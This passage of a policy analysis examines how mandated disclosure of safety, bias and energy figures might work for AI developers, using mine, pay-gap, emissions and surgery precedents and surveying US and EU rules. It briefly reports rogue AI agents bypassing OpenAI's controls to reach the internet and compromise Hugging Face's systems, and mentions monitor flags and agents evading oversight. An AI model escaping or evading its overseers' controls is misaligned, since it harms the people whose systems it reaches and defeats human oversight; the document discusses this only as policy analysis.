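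These results are compatible with those of Christensen and colleagues, because going public may make a mine more dangerous and a duty to report safety may then offset some of the added danger. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners in Gilje and Wittry's sample were ever listed, and mines that change hands may be unusual, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the pattern fits the multitask model's prediction that a stronger reward for revenue reduces effort on safety. It also suggests that a newly listed AI company's average rate of minor failures could look fine while its risk of a rare and serious failure was growing.

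### Pay gaps in Denmark

For fairness, the closest parallel is a 2006 Danish law that required employers with at least 35 staff to produce wage statistics by gender and share them with their employees. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022) compared companies the law covered with companies it did not, before and after the law. They also compared companies just above and just below the size threshold, since a company with 36 employees should otherwise resemble one with 34.

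The law narrowed the pay gap by two percentage points, or 13% of the average gap before the law. A 2018 draft by Bennedsen and colleagues also found a fall of about two points but reported it as a 7% reduction. These percentages imply starting gaps of roughly 15% and 29%, so the two versions of the paper must have measured the starting gap differently. A company that reported its progress on bias only as a percentage could similarly choose its starting point.

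The gap narrowed mainly because men's wages grew more slowly. Suppose men earn $40 an hour and women $34, a gap of 15%. If men instead earned $39.08 and women still earned $34, the gap would be 13%. The company would be treating men and women more equally, so this isn't gaming, but the women would earn no more. In the draft, the researchers also found that the law reduced productivity and the total wage bill.

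An AI developer could narrow a gap in the same way. The chatbot in the landlord example recommended 20 more men than women. The developer could close that gap by making the chatbot recommend 20 more women or 20 fewer men. Either change would improve a bias score that measures only the gap by the same amount. Publishing the recommendation rates for men and women beside the gap would show which change the developer had made.

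### Carbon emissions in Britain

Since 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on a stock market have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares these companies with others in Europe, using records from the EU's carbon market. Those records cover power stations and large factories whether or not the owner has to report to shareholders.

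British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the European ones, and their gross margins did not change significantly. Downar and colleagues had estimated a cut of 14–18% in an earlier version of their paper. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the same law cut emissions by about 16%. Emissions fell in all of these estimates, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of about two.

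The costly operational changes that Jouvenot and Krueger find could be consistent with unchanged margins, because gross margin counts only the direct costs of producing what a company sells. Lower fuel bills would offset some of those costs, and a company could buy new equipment without much effect on its gross margin. The result fits the theoretical prediction that reporting works best where good conduct costs little.

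AI developers already want to save energy, so a reporting duty might have less effect on them, or it might prompt savings that managers had overlooked. An 8% cut would also be easy to miss at a fast-growing company. If a developer's electricity use were set to rise by 50% in a year, it would still rise by 38% after the cut.

### Heart surgery report cards

Disclosure can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) uses national records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to study how these "report cards" affected hospitals and surgeons.

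Dranove and colleagues studied patients who were likely to need heart surgery, whether or not they had it. Counting only deaths after surgery would have missed the patients whom surgeons turned away. The study found that hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 1% risk of dying after the operation. The other 20 are very ill and have a 10% risk of dying with the operation and a 15% risk without it.

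| | Operates on all 100 | Declines the 20 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Declining the sickest patients cuts the surgeon's published death rate by almost two thirds, but total deaths, including those among the patients declined, rise by more than a third. States can adjust the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient often knows things that aren't in the data used for the adjustment.

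The report cards had benefits too. A larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. On balance, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, especially for sicker patients. They limit their conclusion to the short run, and hospitals may have adapted later.

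A chatbot can also turn people away. A developer that reports only its rate of harmful answers about self-harm could improve that rate by making the model end every conversation on the subject, which would leave people in danger without help. Anthropic partly guards against this by also reporting how often its models refuse harmless requests. Hospitals could similarly have published how many patients they declined to operate on.

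### Bonuses for safety

Companies that tie pay to safety, in addition to publishing death rates or violations, create another incentive to hide problems. Christensen and colleagues left minor injuries out of their study partly because workers paid for a good safety record may not report them. Suppose each miner in a crew of 20 gets $500 for a month without an injury. If one of them sprains a wrist, reporting it would cost the crew $10,000, so the miner will probably be tempted to say nothing.

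A safety bonus can also reward the wrong thing even when everyone reports honestly. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed 11 people. The following year, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" and paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

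Transocean based its claim on the frequency and potential severity of incidents across the company. Such rates depend mostly on common accidents, so one catastrophe may barely affect them. AI error rates have the same weakness. In OpenAI's replay of past programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags. If it had also been flagged for shutting down a hospital's computers, the count would have risen only to 35. Executives whose bonuses depended on this count would gain more from preventing two unapproved file deletions than from preventing the shutdown, if all three were flagged as serious.

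One company's bonus scheme doesn't show that tying pay to safety usually fails. A scheme could give catastrophic failures far more weight, or cancel the whole bonus if one occurs. But AI developers have had few catastrophic failures, so such a bonus would rarely distinguish a careful company from a lucky one.

### How far the results carry over to AI

| Figure | Who produces it | What it counts | Can outsiders check it? | Who can react |
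|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine citations | Government inspectors | Violations found on site | Yes, in public records | Investors and executives |
| Danish pay gap | The employer | Wages actually paid | Yes, against payroll records | Employees |
| UK emissions | The company | Greenhouse gases emitted | Partly, from fuel use and carbon-market records | Investors and customers |
| Surgery report cards | The state | Deaths after surgery | Yes, in hospital records | Patients and their doctors |
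| AI safety scores | Mostly the developer | Answers and actions, mostly in tests | Seldom | Customers, regulators and investors |

The surgery report cards score well in every column of this table, since the state published real deaths and anyone affected could respond. They still did harm, because surgeons could choose which patients counted. Mine owners have much less control over what is counted. According to the SEC's rule on mine disclosures, inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and they also make spot inspections and respond to miners' complaints. Owners can't decide where inspectors look, though they can contest a citation, and MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* notes that its counts fall when the agency withdraws one.

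An AI developer usually chooses and grades its own test, so it has more control over its score than surgeons had over theirs. The mine results are a poor guide to what would happen if developers put such scores in their annual reports, but a better guide to the effects of reporting results from an outside body, such as the AI Security Institute's test of Astra. The parallel would be close only if the institute tested every company's models in the same way and the companies published the results even when they were bad.

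The British results apply fairly well to energy use, because developers can meter their electricity and auditors can check the total against the bills. The Danish results apply less well to bias scores, because wages are an outcome that matters to the people the law protects, whereas the BBQ score counts answers to multiple-choice questions. Danish employees could also use the figures to ask for a raise, but a rental applicant passed over by a chatbot would probably never learn that the landlord had used one.

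*Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses how far the mine results apply to disclosure in other SEC filings. One limit is that the law drew attention to records that few people had seen. Investors already hear about prominent AI failures from the news, so repeating them in an annual report might add little. A bias score deep in a long system card is more like a citation on MSHA's website, and moving it to the annual report could attract new attention.

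The three laws that helped had moderate effects, reducing injuries, the pay gap or emissions by around a tenth. An effect of that size would be very hard to detect in AI models, because much larger changes can happen without any such law. For example, the rate of unwanted outcomes in OpenAI's office tests fell by more than 80% from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Christensen and colleagues also compared more than 26,000 mines over 12 years, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they keep changing their tests.

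## Rules in force and proposals for reporting safety beside financial results

No AI law yet requires companies to include a safety record compiled by outsiders in their financial reports, as the Dodd-Frank Act did for mining companies. The AI laws in force in December 2026 mostly require developers to provide descriptions and incident reports, and much of this information goes only to governments.

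| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it demands | Who checks | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Descriptions, risk summaries, incident reports | The state reviews incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | The same, with faster incident reports | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
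| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | An independent auditor | Same as New York |
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | Technical documents, including an energy figure | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Incident reports, among other duties | National authorities or the AI Office | Nothing until the duties apply |
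| US federal law | No general AI duty | Reports of material cyber incidents from listed companies | The SEC | SEC penalties and investor lawsuits |

### California, New York and Illinois

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets these requirements. The law doesn't require a bias score or energy figure, and developers can report even the risk results in words rather than numbers.

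The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that recommended fewer women than men to a million landlords would not meet this definition. A fall in share prices would not meet it either, because the law does not count lost equity value as property damage.

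The ban on false statements is just as narrow. It covers only a developer's statements about catastrophic risk and about following its own safety framework, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that invented a bias score would not break this rule, though it might break general laws on deception. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. Strauss and O'Reilly put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, so the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

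Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The public can't request these reports and will get only anonymized yearly totals, starting in 2027.

Most kinds of critical incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had bypassed its controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). If nobody was hurt, this would count as a critical incident only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each condition.

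New York's law requires nearly the same reports but gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents. An amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office within the state's financial regulator will run the law. The office may impose additional reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could presumably require companies to report numbers without a new law.

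Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a large developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

California and New York can penalize a large developer for breaking its framework, but developers write their own frameworks. Stricter checks could therefore lead them to promise to test for bioweapons risks "as appropriate" rather than every three months, because the vaguer promise is easier to keep.

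All three states also require large developers to submit a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their use of their own models. Developers will therefore prepare safety reports about as often as financial ones, but the states keep these summaries confidential.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a number. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation that includes their test results. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) adds the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" to that documentation. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources it used.

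Such estimates can vary widely with the developer's assumptions. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt for 100 days, the chips use 24 gigawatt-hours. Assuming that cooling and other equipment add 10% brings the total to 26.4 gigawatt-hours, while assuming 40% brings it to 33.6. The Commission is still gathering evidence on how to treat energy. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* reports that the Commission has asked developers to help.

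Investors won't see the energy figure unless the developer chooses to publish it. Developers give such information to the AI Office only on request under the code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published to help them comply, and the office must keep it confidential. The public gets a summary of the training data, written to a fixed template.

The AI Office's full enforcement role began on August 2, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Article 101 of the Act allows the 3% fine for giving the regulator misleading information. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be $138 million, so a false energy figure could bring a far larger fine in the EU than a false statement about catastrophic risk would in California.

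Developers of the most powerful models already have to report serious incidents, and the Commission published a form for this in November 2025. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery to August 2028. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* includes incident reporting among the delayed duties. The delay matters for bias because the Act counts a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, which could include discrimination by a hiring tool.

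The Omnibus also lets any developer process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that developers have no duty under the Omnibus to look for these biases. The permission makes it harder for developers to claim that privacy law kept them from testing, so not reporting on bias should look a little more suspicious than before.

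### Federal law in the United States

US federal law does not generally require developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is, but this does not require companies to publish safety figures.

The larger uncertainty is whether the state laws will survive. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI rules, and in August 2026 KPMG still considered it unclear whether the administration would use the order against these three laws. A House draft from June would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate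 draft would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither had become law by early December. A three-year ban starting in 2027 could end the state reports before they had produced much evidence, since New York's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029.

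### A risk statement for the public

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, covering how its products could harm people who don't own its shares. Anthropic would have to disclose who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

He argues that investors need this information too. Suppose an AI tool saves an accountant ten hours a week, but checking its output takes four, so the real saving is six. If the accountant stops checking, the saving looks like ten hours until the errors surface, and the company selling the tool may have promised its investors growth based on the ten-hour figure.

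A written statement has no score to game and can cover harms that nobody has a good test for, so it should crowd out less work than a single published number. But the company would decide which harms to discuss and could leave some out, and the warnings in securities filings show how easily such text becomes boilerplate. A better version would require the company to address each risk on a list that someone else maintains, such as Chakravorti's register of AI risks, or explain why it doesn't apply. Lawmakers could build on the reports that Delaware already requires from public benefit corporations.

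### Standard figures per token

Strauss and O'Reilly want all AI companies to report the token figures missing from Anthropic's prospectus, along with how much of their contracted computing capacity is in use. They think that existing SEC rules can force Anthropic to disclose more about its contracts with cloud companies, but that token figures need a new standard for the industry.

The last item, capacity in use, is essential for interpreting the others. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs are largely fixed in the short run. If a company pays $6 billion a quarter for computing and processes 2,000 trillion tokens, each million tokens costs $3. If demand rises to 3,000 trillion tokens, the cost falls to $2, even though neither the models nor the chips have become more efficient.

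Accounting can also change a company's cost per token. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and spreads the costs over time. This switch alone could change the figure between two quarters.

Companies would find it difficult to withhold the figures, because an auditor could compare them with the accounts. Gaming them would be easier, because a model that gives longer answers than users need produces more tokens from the same fixed capacity, which lowers the cost per token. Reporting the figures could also crowd out safety work. If a second model checks every answer for dangerous content and adds 5% to the cost, a company could improve its figure by switching that model off. Companies should therefore report the computing they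 use for safety checks separately.

### A four-day rule for AI incidents

Listed companies have four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is material to investors. They must describe its nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. A similar rule for AI might cover an agent that spends customers' money without permission. A bill in Congress would go further by making companies report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor said this would help catch problems early and alert others to them.

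The effect would depend mostly on which events trigger the reporting deadline. If only material incidents counted, most would go unreported, as they do in existing filings. The mine-safety law avoids this problem because it has no materiality threshold. But an AI company could not report everything, since OpenAI's monitor raised mild flags on GPT-6 Astra in more than 13% of past programming tasks. A fixed list of serious events, such as unauthorized payments above a certain amount, would be more practical.

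Under the cyber rule, the reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, so a slow decision delays the report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a 72-hour deadline that runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred. An AI disclosure rule for investors could use the same starting point.

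A company could still avoid reporting incidents by monitoring less, just as it could avoid a bad test result by not running the test. It could also grade incidents as less serious than they were. Publishing the share of activity it monitors would expose reduced monitoring, and having outsiders regrade a sample of incidents would help against lenient grading. An SEC rule would also not cover developers that stay private.

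### How developers use AI to build AI

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), this would give Washington a closer look at that use. The disclosures would cover work inside the company, which customers and outside testers can't see.

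A description of how much research AI does would be safer than a percentage. A company that says AI does 60% of its research might mean 60% of the code, the experiments or the working hours, and it could change its definition when another looked better. Investors would probably welcome a rise as a sign of faster progress, whereas a regulator might worry that people were checking less of the work. If the figure appeared beside revenue, companies could feel pressure to raise it and cut back on human review.

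This is one case where reporting to a regulator first makes sense, because the regulator could ask who approves the AI's changes without the answer affecting the share price.

### Templates, safe harbors and outside tests

With a standard template, readers can see when a company has withheld a result, because the row is empty. California's lawmakers wrote that the public needs "standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 doesn't set a standard format for test results. The EU's technical documentation form could be a starting point for reporting energy use, though developers fill it in for regulators rather than the public.

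With a template, every developer also knows what to prepare for. The safest items to standardize are the facts about a test, such as who ran it, which version of the model they tested and how many prompts they used. Standardizing these facts still allows the prompts to change.

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. SB 53's exception for good-faith statements works like a narrow safe harbor. A wider one might lead companies to publish exact failure rates instead of vague warnings, because exact figures would carry less legal risk. But it would also make exaggeration less risky. In the model by Friedman and colleagues, halving the cost of misreporting would double the expected exaggeration.

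A narrower safe harbor could avoid this by protecting only results that come from an outside tester and that the company agreed in advance to publish, good or bad. That way, the company would not control the score or decide whether to release it.

Reuel and colleagues also call for stronger independent evaluation and shared infrastructure to collect outsiders' results. One federal proposal, the GAAIA, would require assessment by an independent third party, whereas the EU relies on manufacturers' own declarations of compliance, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Outside testing should reduce gaming and withholding if the tester picks the questions and the company can't shop around for a lenient tester. It does less to prevent crowding out, because developers would still concentrate on whatever they knew the tester measured.

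### Costs, secrets and disputed measures

Fixed costs take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. If a yearly audit and its paperwork cost $5 million, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. The state laws mostly avoid this problem by placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also simplifies the paperwork on high-risk systems for companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets.

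Critics of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, argued that a fixed computing threshold would become obsolete. They said it could catch routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

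The trade-secret objection is strongest for token and energy figures. A competitor could use quarterly token volumes to work out a company's prices and demand, and training energy to estimate how much computing a model needed. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets if they explain the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full text for five years. Delaying figures by a few months or reporting ranges might serve investors better than redaction, because they could still follow the trend.

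Delays in writing technical standards helped persuade the EU to postpone its high-risk rules, but standards can also come too early. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular bias test into law, since the test might be useless within two years, but it is a weaker objection to requiring companies to publish the results of whatever tests they run.

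Bias is also hard to reduce to one official score because people disagree about what it is. A regulator would have to decide whether the score should measure stereotypes, unequal decisions or political slant, and a new government might change that choice. Companies could then end up optimizing for the current government's definition of bias. Publishing the underlying rates for each group would leave more of the judgment to readers, though someone would still have to choose which groups and decisions to count.

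### A mock quarterly table

Even a short and accurate table can mislead. The company and all the numbers here are invented:

| Invented figures | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Bias score (zero is best) | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Serious incidents | 12 | 9 |
| Energy per median prompt | 0.30 watt-hours | 0.24 watt-hours |

A reader would probably conclude that the company had grown by 30% while becoming fairer, safer and greener. The company also has these figures, which it left out:

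| Invented figures, not published | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of usage on the model with the bias score | 100% | 20% |
| Tasks done by agents | 100 million | 200 million |
| Share of those tasks monitored | 60% | 30% |
| Prompts | 100 billion | 150 billion |
| Mean energy per prompt | 0.60 watt-hours | 0.70 watt-hours |

The bias score fell because the company reported the result for its newly launched model. Four fifths of usage was still on the old model, which scored 1.0%, so most users saw no change. Weighted by usage across both models, the score was 0.88%.

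The company found 9 incidents, down from 12, but it also monitored a smaller share of its agents' work. If incidents were equally common in the tasks it didn't monitor, the total rose from about 20 to about 30, while the rate per task fell by a quarter because the agents did twice as much work. A customer deciding whether to use an agent would care about the rate, and a regulator worried about overall harm would care about the total. With so few incidents, the drop from 12 to 9 could also easily be chance.

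Energy per median prompt fell by 20% while total energy use rose by 75%, from 60 to 105 gigawatt-hours. The number of prompts grew, and some were now long jobs for agents, which raised the mean energy per prompt but not the median. Energy use per dollar of revenue rose by about 35%, so the median would have misled even an investor interested only in costs.

Two quarters of figures can't show that safety costs this company nothing, or even that it drives sales. Putting revenue at the top also encourages readers to infer one or the other, since all four figures improved together. The company might have earned some of the extra revenue by letting its agents do more work with less monitoring.
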